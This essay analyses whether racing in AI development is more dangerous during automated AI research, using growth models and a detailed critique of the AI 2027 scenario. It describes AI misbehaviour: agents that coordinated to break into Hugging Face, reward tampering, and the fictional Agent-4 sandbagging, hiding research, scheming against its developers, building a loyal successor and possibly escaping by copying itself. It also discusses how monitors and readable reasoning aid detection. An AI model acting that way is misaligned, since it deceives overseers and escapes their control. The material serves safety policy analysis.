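# Racing during automated AI research compared with racing earlier in AI development

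## The claim and the stages of development it compares

In debates about AI safety, *racing* means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would if no rival were close. Companies race each other for customers and investment, and governments worry about other countries getting ahead. Researchers disagree about when racing does the most harm. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and many researchers expect them to do most of it within a few years, at which point progress may speed up sharply. Some think the danger is greatest during that short period. If they are right, a month of racing today may be much less dangerous than a month of racing once AI does the research. Companies need to estimate this difference when deciding whether to slow down now, as do governments when deciding what kind of slowdown to require.

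### Training, misalignment and leads

A *frontier* model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by feeding huge amounts of text and practice problems to a very large mathematical network and adjusting the network's numbers until its answers improve. The main input is *compute*, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to slow AI down, divides a company's compute into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so while a chip is being used to test whether a model is safe, it can't be used to make the next model more capable or to earn money.

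*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers do not write a model's goals into it directly. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. A model that learns to pass by tampering with the test receives the same reward as one that does the work. If the model is weak, the result is bad software. The worry here is the extreme case, in which a capable misaligned system permanently escapes human control.

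Competition can cut into safety by leaving less time for testing. For example, a safety team at an AI company might ask for six weeks to check whether a new model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being watched. If a competitor then announces a launch, the company could cut the six weeks to two, and the team would sign off after checking only what it had time for. Dario Amodei, who has a stake in the matter because he runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute.

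How hard a company feels it must race depends on its *lead*, the number of months a rival would need to reach its present capability. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn from American algorithms and train on the outputs of American models, and they would have less to learn from if American progress stopped.

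### The milestones

The terms for the stages of development come from the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project building advanced AI. The group has since offered a more vivid test, under which a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

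Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, a skill that the forecasters call research taste. The *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher, though despite the name it doesn't have to be better. At that point AI research no longer needs humans. *Top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Lifland (2026) described it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

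The *critical period* is the period when AI systems do most AI research and capabilities rise fastest. These milestones can mark its start and end, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. *Takeoff* is the rise in capability over that period or beyond it. Older writing defined takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Cotra (2026) complained in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, with some justification, that both of those terms are hard to pin down. The milestones are easier to pin down, though a company could still argue for months over whether it had reached one.

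No one knows yet how long the critical period would last. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes it would take a year and a half at full speed. In August 2026, its staff's median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

### Three speeds

"AI is moving too fast" can refer to at least three things, and they can move separately.

*Release cadence*, the speed the public sees, is how often companies put new models on the market. On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gave it 61 points on its general index, one more than Google's previous release (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The new model also cost about 17 percent less per task and took about 40 percent less time. But two models from other companies still scored higher, so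 the launch did not advance the frontier on this measure.

A second speed is the rate at which companies' best internal models improve, whether or not anyone outside can use them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources to report that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The size of the gap is hard to check from outside, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, release cadence at the frontier would drop to zero while the internal models kept improving.

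It isn't clear that this would make anyone safer. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any customer involvement. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation from one another on a cybersecurity test, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board.

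*Automated AI research* is AI systems doing the coding, experiments and design work that produce better AI systems. The third speed is how fast this practice spreads. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They also point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen before outsiders noticed. A model can improve a lot at law or medicine without speeding up AI research, while a modest gain in running experiments might speed it up considerably.

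*Pacing* is the usual word for deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. It can target any of these speeds, and a rule that slows one may not affect another. A *waiting period* is a rule that a new model may not be used to build stronger models until a set time has passed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the passage about it and finds it feeble. Such a rule does not stop the company from selling the model on the first day. The AI Futures Project raises the possibility of a wait of about nine months and notes, as a benefit, that the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could build with it. A ban on new releases would instead hold back the product without restricting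 the research.

The argument about the critical period is mainly about the speed of internal improvement and automated research. How often companies release models matters indirectly, because releases bring in money and put pressure on rivals. Someone who says that racing now is dangerous because Google has launched four models in seven weeks may have a good point, but is making a different argument.

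### Two claims

The view that haste matters most in the critical period contains two claims. The *concentration claim* is that most of the risk from misalignment falls in the critical period. The *comparison claim* is that a month of haste in that period therefore does far more harm than a month of haste now. People often infer the second claim from the first without arguing for the inference.

The *hazard* is the chance per month of an irreversible catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Monthly hazards add up, so in an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over twelve months. This gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11 percent, that the catastrophe happens within those twelve months. There are two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* builds up with the time spent running a model, because each month in use gives a misaligned system another month in which it could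 cause a catastrophe. *Step hazard* comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If a company takes twice as long over the same advance, it takes on more months of state hazard but the same step hazard.

The concentration claim is about where the total hazard lies, while the comparison claim is about how much that total would change if developers cut one month from the schedule. Determining that change requires knowing what would have happened in that month.

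Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, with 2 percentage points falling in the 24 months before the Automated Coder and 18 in a critical period of 12 months, spread evenly within each period. The concentration claim is true here, since nine tenths of the risk falls in a third of the time. Now suppose haste removes one month, either today or halfway through the critical period, when 9 points of risk remain. Suppose also that developers would have spent that month on safety research, and that a month of such research cuts all remaining risk by a tenth. The research would have removed 2 points of risk if done today, but only 0.9 points if done halfway through the critical period. Haste today therefore does more than twice as much harm, even though nearly all the danger comes later, because early research reduces all the risk that follows it.

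Different assumptions about the lost month give quite different answers:

| What the lost month would have held | Change in risk if lost today | Change in risk if lost halfway through the critical period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, equally productive at both dates | +2.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Safety research, five times as productive in the critical period | +2.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Safety research, but today's lessons do not carry over to critical-period models | +0.2 points | +0.9 points |
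| Waiting only, where all the danger is step hazard | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting only, where all the danger is state hazard | −0.1 points | −1.5 points |

The comparison claim is true in the second and third rows, and if both of their assumptions hold together, the ratio is more than twenty to one (4.5 points against 0.2). Defenders of the claim need a ratio like that, and they get it by assuming that AI help makes late safety research much more productive and that research on today's models teaches little about later ones. Neither assumption is part of the concentration claim. In the bottom row, haste lowers the risk, because the lost month would only have been another month of exposure to a dangerous system that nobody was making safer. The numbers are made up, and the real value of a month at each stage is disputed. But the concentration claim is true in every row, so it doesn't determine whether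 the comparison claim is true.

### Who leans which way

Several writers lean towards slowing down most late in development. The AI Futures Project states that "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion" (the rapid acceleration that automated research might set off). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that, under many settings of his model, it is best to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. An earlier forum post, *Slowing AI*, takes a milder view that, roughly speaking, time is more valuable near the end, though this depends on what the time is for, and the size of the difference is unclear.

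Others want to slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but wants developers to slow down during "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Häggström would stop, and compares Anthropic's plan to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, calls for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, even though the project cares most about slowing down late.

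Much of this disagreement is about when AI research will be automated. Jurkovic expects AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027, which would make "now" and "the critical period" nearly the same time. A person can therefore fully accept the comparison claim and still want to stop this winter. Rejecting the claim requires thinking that a month of racing would matter about as much even if the Automated Coder were still years away.

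## Why progress may speed up when AI does the research

The critical period will be short only if progress speeds up once AI does the research. The usual argument for a speedup is that better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. But research also tends to get harder as it advances, so the length of the critical period depends on whether this feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty.

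### A workforce that improves itself

Developers can improve AI by using more or better chips, or by getting more out of the chips they already have. The second approach, called *software progress*, includes better training methods, better data and better code around the model. AI could speed up software progress first. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while improved chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

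Once an AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many using tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models working on research tasks of up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

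This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, which may not be true at first. The first AI to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to equal one second of an expert's thought, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computing power needed, so the large workforce would still arrive, perhaps only a little later.

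A big workforce makes research faster, but it doesn't necessarily make research keep getting faster. Forethought, a research group, illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress is slowing down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

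If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, two researchers write the next 3 papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

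### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labor, human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per month:

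growth rate = E^λ / A^β

While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it depends on the software itself. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research labor, then E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The software's percentage growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*. When r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls.

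The step E = kA is the weakest in the derivation. It is reasonable if better software only makes models cheaper to run, since a company can then run more copies. If better software makes models smarter, the equation also has to convert that gain into an equivalent number of extra researchers, and Chan and colleagues concede that their use of a simple proportion is questionable. The proportion may be too cautious, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might never do what one genius could.

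For a worked example, take λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so that r is 1.25. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, the total time for all of them is

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

An infinite number of doublings would therefore take 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, software would become infinitely good in just under four years. The first twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, would take about 7.2 times as long as the first one, and all later doublings combined would take about half as long as the first.

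This can't happen, because some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available, and a fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software is. So r must eventually fall below 1. Economists have also mostly checked equations of this form against growth of a few percent a year, which is much slower than the growth in question here. The equation is more useful for the first several doublings, if the limits are far enough away. Forethought thinks they probably are. It argues that humans are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and so unlikely to be near the maximum. The first fully automated researchers will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain does in growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

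### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can measure r for AI researchers yet, so estimates are based on human research. They come from comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

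Starting from these figures, Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4, because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and most new capabilities. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when researchers had more chips every year, and in this scenario they wouldn't. Both adjustments are mostly judgment, and the final range extends by a factor of two on either side of 1. Forethought calls a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely", which seems about as strong a claim as that range can support.

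Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of them, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

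The average for λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. A likely explanation is that companies were buying chips while they were hiring, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look higher than it is.

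The 17 months also depend heavily on the first doubling taking 4.5 months, which is roughly how long a doubling takes today, with people still doing much of the work. Millions of AI researchers might start much faster, and Forethought's rough guess is a month or two per doubling. If the first doubling took 1.5 months, the 17 months would shrink to less than six.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year. Their estimate combines three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to later research, and the distance to the ultimate limits of efficiency. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half, which is slower than Davidson and Houlden's fastest scenarios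 but still quick enough to make the critical period a distinct stage.

### What could slow it down

The most serious objection is that researchers need chips for experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case in which compute contributes about two thirds of research output and labor one third. Doubling labor alone then raises output by only 26 percent, and the returns fall by a factor of about three, to below 1. Applying the same cut to the averages Chan and colleagues used lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.47. Each doubling would then take about 46 percent longer than the one before.

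Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works only if small experiments remain informative. Efficiency gains also let companies train bigger models, and if researchers have to test every idea at close to full size, the larger experiments will cancel the gains. There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs doing research might also waste fewer experiments by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as they have learned what they wanted to know. But some methods work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues conclude that more data is needed to settle whether small experiments are enough. This is probably the biggest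 uncertainty about whether the critical period would last months or years.

Another objection is that some research tasks may resist automation. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, people would still have to do the remaining tenth, and research could go at most ten times faster. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research in several linked sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Chan and colleagues infer from this work that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

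Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them, is an obvious possible bottleneck. If it resisted automation for years, the Automated Coder would arrive well before the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the first half of the critical period would be long and fairly slow. But there are signs that research taste may be automated sooner. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts in some situations at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

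AI research may also be easier to automate than other expert work, because an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. Patel (2026) relies partly on this kind of argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but after watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, he now expects it by 2030. In biology, by contrast, progress may depend on slow and expensive laboratory experiments. So AI might master AI research quickly but take longer to outdo experts at everything else, which would lengthen the second half of the critical period, between the Superhuman AI Researcher and top-expert-dominating AI.

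Training also takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, so a critical period that needed four such runs in a row would last at least a year, no matter how many researchers the company had. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain allows a run to be three times shorter and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Forethought thinks retraining is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one, though it is unclear how far either method can go.

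Nobody knows how many software doublings separate the Automated Coder from top-expert-dominating AI, so none of this directly gives the length of the critical period. The table shows how long six or ten doublings would take under different assumptions. Both numbers are arbitrary, and every row assumes a fixed supply of chips.

| Case | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Six doublings | Ten doublings |
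|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's fast example | 1 month | 63% as long | 2.5 months | 2.7 months |
| Averages used by Chan and colleagues | 4.5 months | 76% as long | 15 months | 18 months |
| The worked example above | 4.5 months | 87% as long | 20 months | 26 months |
| Steady growth | 4.5 months | Equally long | 27 months | 45 months |
| Forethought's example of slowing progress | 1 month | 35% longer | 14 months | 4.5 years |
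| Returns cut to a third by lack of compute | 4.5 months | 46% longer | 7 years | 35 years |

Six doublings take about as long in the fifth row as in the second, although progress is slowing down in one and speeding up in the other. A large speed-up at the start can make up for poor returns afterwards, at least for a while. For a critical period of only a few doublings, the starting speed could matter just as much as whether r is above 1, which is what most of the debate is about. The last row is probably too pessimistic because companies will keep buying chips, though in the faster rows the critical period would be over before many new chips arrived.

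### How much of the research AI does now

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the people. But hours are a poor measure of contribution. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the text the agents produced, and people decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

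OpenAI's November follow-up estimated how often agents complete tasks without help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share completed unaided rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

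OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase isn't purely a measure of better models. If researchers now give agents harder tasks within each band, the models have improved more than the figures suggest. If researchers have learned which tasks to avoid giving them, the models have improved less. The spread between kinds of task is more informative for the bottleneck argument. Agents do one part of research well three times more often than another, as we would expect if people will have to keep doing the parts that agents do poorly for some time.

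METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's report, which attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the important data points, so outsiders can't fully check that conclusion.

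Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labor. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the Manhattan Project would still not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. If labor contributes only a third of research output, as in Ho and Whitfill's case, then doubling output without more chips takes eight times as much labor. METR's result could therefore mean that AI has already multiplied effective research labor several times. It could also mean that compute matters less than in Ho and Whitfill's case, which would make later acceleration easier.

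Software was already improving fast before most of this automation. Chan and colleagues assume that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold every year. That figure comes from a December 2025 estimate by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Growing supplies of chips may account for part of the gain, since researchers may need a lot of chips to find more efficient algorithms.

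Companies are still adding chips and people to AI research. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to keep research accelerating without these additions, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

### If the acceleration is mild

If chips turn out to be a tight constraint, or research taste takes a decade to automate, AI might still overtake human experts, but over many years. Regulators could respond to one generation of models before the next arrived, and safety researchers would have longer to study each one. A company could still race recklessly, but avoiding this would not matter much more in one year than in another.

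The earlier invented example shows how much this matters. It put 2 percentage points of risk in the 24 months before the Automated Coder, or about 0.08 points a month, and 18 points in the critical period. If the critical period lasted 15 months, as in the table's second row, each month would carry 1.2 points, about 14 times as much as a month before it. If it lasted seven years, as in the last row, each month would carry about 0.2 points, only two and a half times as much. The critical period would still hold nine tenths of the risk, so the concentration claim would still be true in a sense. But it would apply to most of the next decade, and a month of haste just before the period began would be hard to distinguish from a month of haste just after.

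## What the AI 2027 scenario shows and what it assumes

The best-known account of the critical period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how an American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by December 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project. His team wrote each period by asking what would most plausibly happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

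In the scenario, the company cuts corners for two years with few serious consequences. Then, in September and October 2027, a few researchers notice that its newest AI is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop. The story then splits into two endings, one in which almost everyone dies and another in which most people become rich.

### Five models in two years

The American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. OpenBrain builds four main models and, in the ending where it keeps racing, a fifth.

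| Model | First in use | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Alignment | DeepCent's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times, later 2 | Flatters users, and lies in a few staged tests | About 6 months (mid-2026) |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned, with some flattery | China steals the model in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, reaching 10 by June | Misaligned, but not plotting against the company | 2 months (August) |
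| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Secretly works against the company | 2 months |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Each copy far outdoes the best human researcher | Serves Agent-4 | 3 months |

A speed-up of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the story, and more computing power accounts for the rest. Chips arrive no faster, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about five times faster.

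The models become less aligned as they improve because their training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain can check their honesty only on a narrow range of questions. The researchers catch Agent-3 lying less often as training continues, but they don't know whether it has become more honest or just better at lying.

OpenBrain also makes its models' reasoning harder to read. Until March 2027, the models reason in written words, which people can check. Agent-3 instead passes itself long lists of numbers, a method called neuralese, which might carry more than a thousand times as much information. Researchers then have to ask the model to summarize its thoughts. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in English that reflects their actual reasoning, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story will be too pessimistic.

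DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain partly because Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The Chinese government has also merged the country's AI projects into one. By August, DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, but DeepCent is still only two months behind.

### The vote

The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, which ought to make them worse, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as would be expected if Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Detectors that monitor its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they have raised false alarms before. The safety team has also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned and found that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. This result shows that Agent-4 could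 be scheming without anyone knowing, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Management hesitates because DeepCent is close behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after the outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. Concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. The CEO suggests more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

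A six-week safety test, like the one in the first section's example, would use up most of OpenBrain's two-month lead. At Agent-4's pace, OpenBrain would also forgo about six years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those six weeks. A committee member could think Agent-4 was probably dangerous and still vote to continue, if she expected a pause to let DeepCent finish first with an AI that was no safer.

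The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the outcome.

A close rival is a better reason to refuse to stop alone than to refuse a joint stop. In AI 2027, China is interested in an arms control treaty as early as August, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in November in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

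### Two endings, four months apart

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government. By the end of December 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control, though the AI does not kill them until mid-2030. In terms of the hazard defined earlier, the irreversible catastrophe happens during an optimistic holiday season in late 2027, more than two years before most people find out.

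The slowdown ending differs in these ways:

- OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to send one another messages in English.
- It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise as before.
- The larger team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 and catches them contradicting one another. It learns that Agent-4 has been hiding research that would help people understand and control it. OpenBrain shuts the model down and goes back to older ones.
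- The company trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English, and avoids rewarding it for making the reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would notice if it plotted.
- The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.
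- Hundreds more alignment researchers join and use Safer-1 to test training methods. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is actually aligned.

Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 70 for Agent-4 by that point. DeepCent catches up by December. Safer-2 is only about as capable in January as Agent-4 was in October, so switching to the Safer models has set OpenBrain back about three months. OpenBrain then pulls ahead again because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

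By then OpenBrain is racing again. AIs have written most of the safety case for the superintelligent model, Safer-4, and the human researchers can no longer keep up. Some of them beg for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. This time the AI is aligned, and a small group of executives and officials controls it. AI 2027 presents the vote to slow down as the better choice, but it doesn't recommend this ending as a plan.

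### What the conclusion depends on

The decisive choice falls in a single month because *AI 2027* assumes a fast takeoff, a small lead and late detection. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything in about a year, though *AI 2027* acknowledges that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the three months between the warning signs and the loss of control would become fifteen, leaving time to test Agent-4 properly, hold an election or negotiate a treaty. At five times the speed, they would become less than three weeks, and the committee might not have time to meet.

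A longer lead would weaken the main argument for carrying on. If DeepCent were a year behind, OpenBrain could spend four months fixing its AI and still be comfortably ahead. The lead is small partly because of decisions OpenBrain made before the critical period began. It put speed ahead of security, so China could steal Agent-2 in February, a month before OpenBrain fully automated coding. As a result, OpenBrain had less time than it needed for safety work in October.

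The timing of detection also matters. If researchers had recognized in April that Agent-3's dishonesty was a serious problem, they could have stopped when AI was speeding up research only fourfold. If they had never caught Agent-4, there would have been no vote. A footnote in AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected. In that case, the extra months would help only if someone decided to slow down without evidence, or if the delay itself made detection more likely.

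The slowdown ending also assumes that alignment is fairly easy once enough people work on it with good AI tools. Researchers go from a deceptive Agent-4 to an aligned Safer-2 in about three months. This is similar to the first section's case where safety research becomes much more productive during the critical period. Under that assumption, a few months' restraint can prevent disaster. If the work took three years, a four-month slowdown would probably lead to the same disaster as racing, slightly later.

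AI 2027 shows how the comparison claim could be true, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Its race ending follows what seemed most plausible to its authors. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same starting point by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, which is partly why the slowdown works.

### What a scenario can support

Writing out a scenario can still reveal problems that a general argument would miss. A general argument can claim that a company would stop if its AI were dangerous without specifying what evidence the company would have, who would see it or what the company would lose by stopping. AI 2027 fills in these details believably, and they don't favor stopping. It also identifies decisions that could change the outcome, such as whether to let models reason in a form people can't read.

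We can't tell from the AI 2027 scenario how likely its events are. If a story has ten important steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 percent. The scenario has two endings, but that doesn't mean each has a 50 percent chance.

Most scenario writers offer several futures without choosing between them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five to help policymakers test their assumptions. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also describes five, including some in which AI capabilities level off. The AI 2027 team aimed for predictive accuracy instead, which makes its story easier to check against events but also encourages readers to treat a single path as the forecast.

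### Criticism and replies

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a 2025 response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the story as too hopeful. The critic, who does not speak for the whole institute, thinks the race ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

The scenario assumes that Agent-4 doesn't escape. One critic expects it to foresee a shutdown, perhaps by reading AI 2027 itself, and copy itself elsewhere first. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered this, and argue in a footnote that escaping would usually not be worth the risk for an AI that the company already trusts to design its successor, because someone might notice. They also list reasons they could be wrong, including that Agent-4 might not be able to make its successor loyal. If the critic is right, the committee's vote comes too late to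 help, and the important decisions have to be made earlier.

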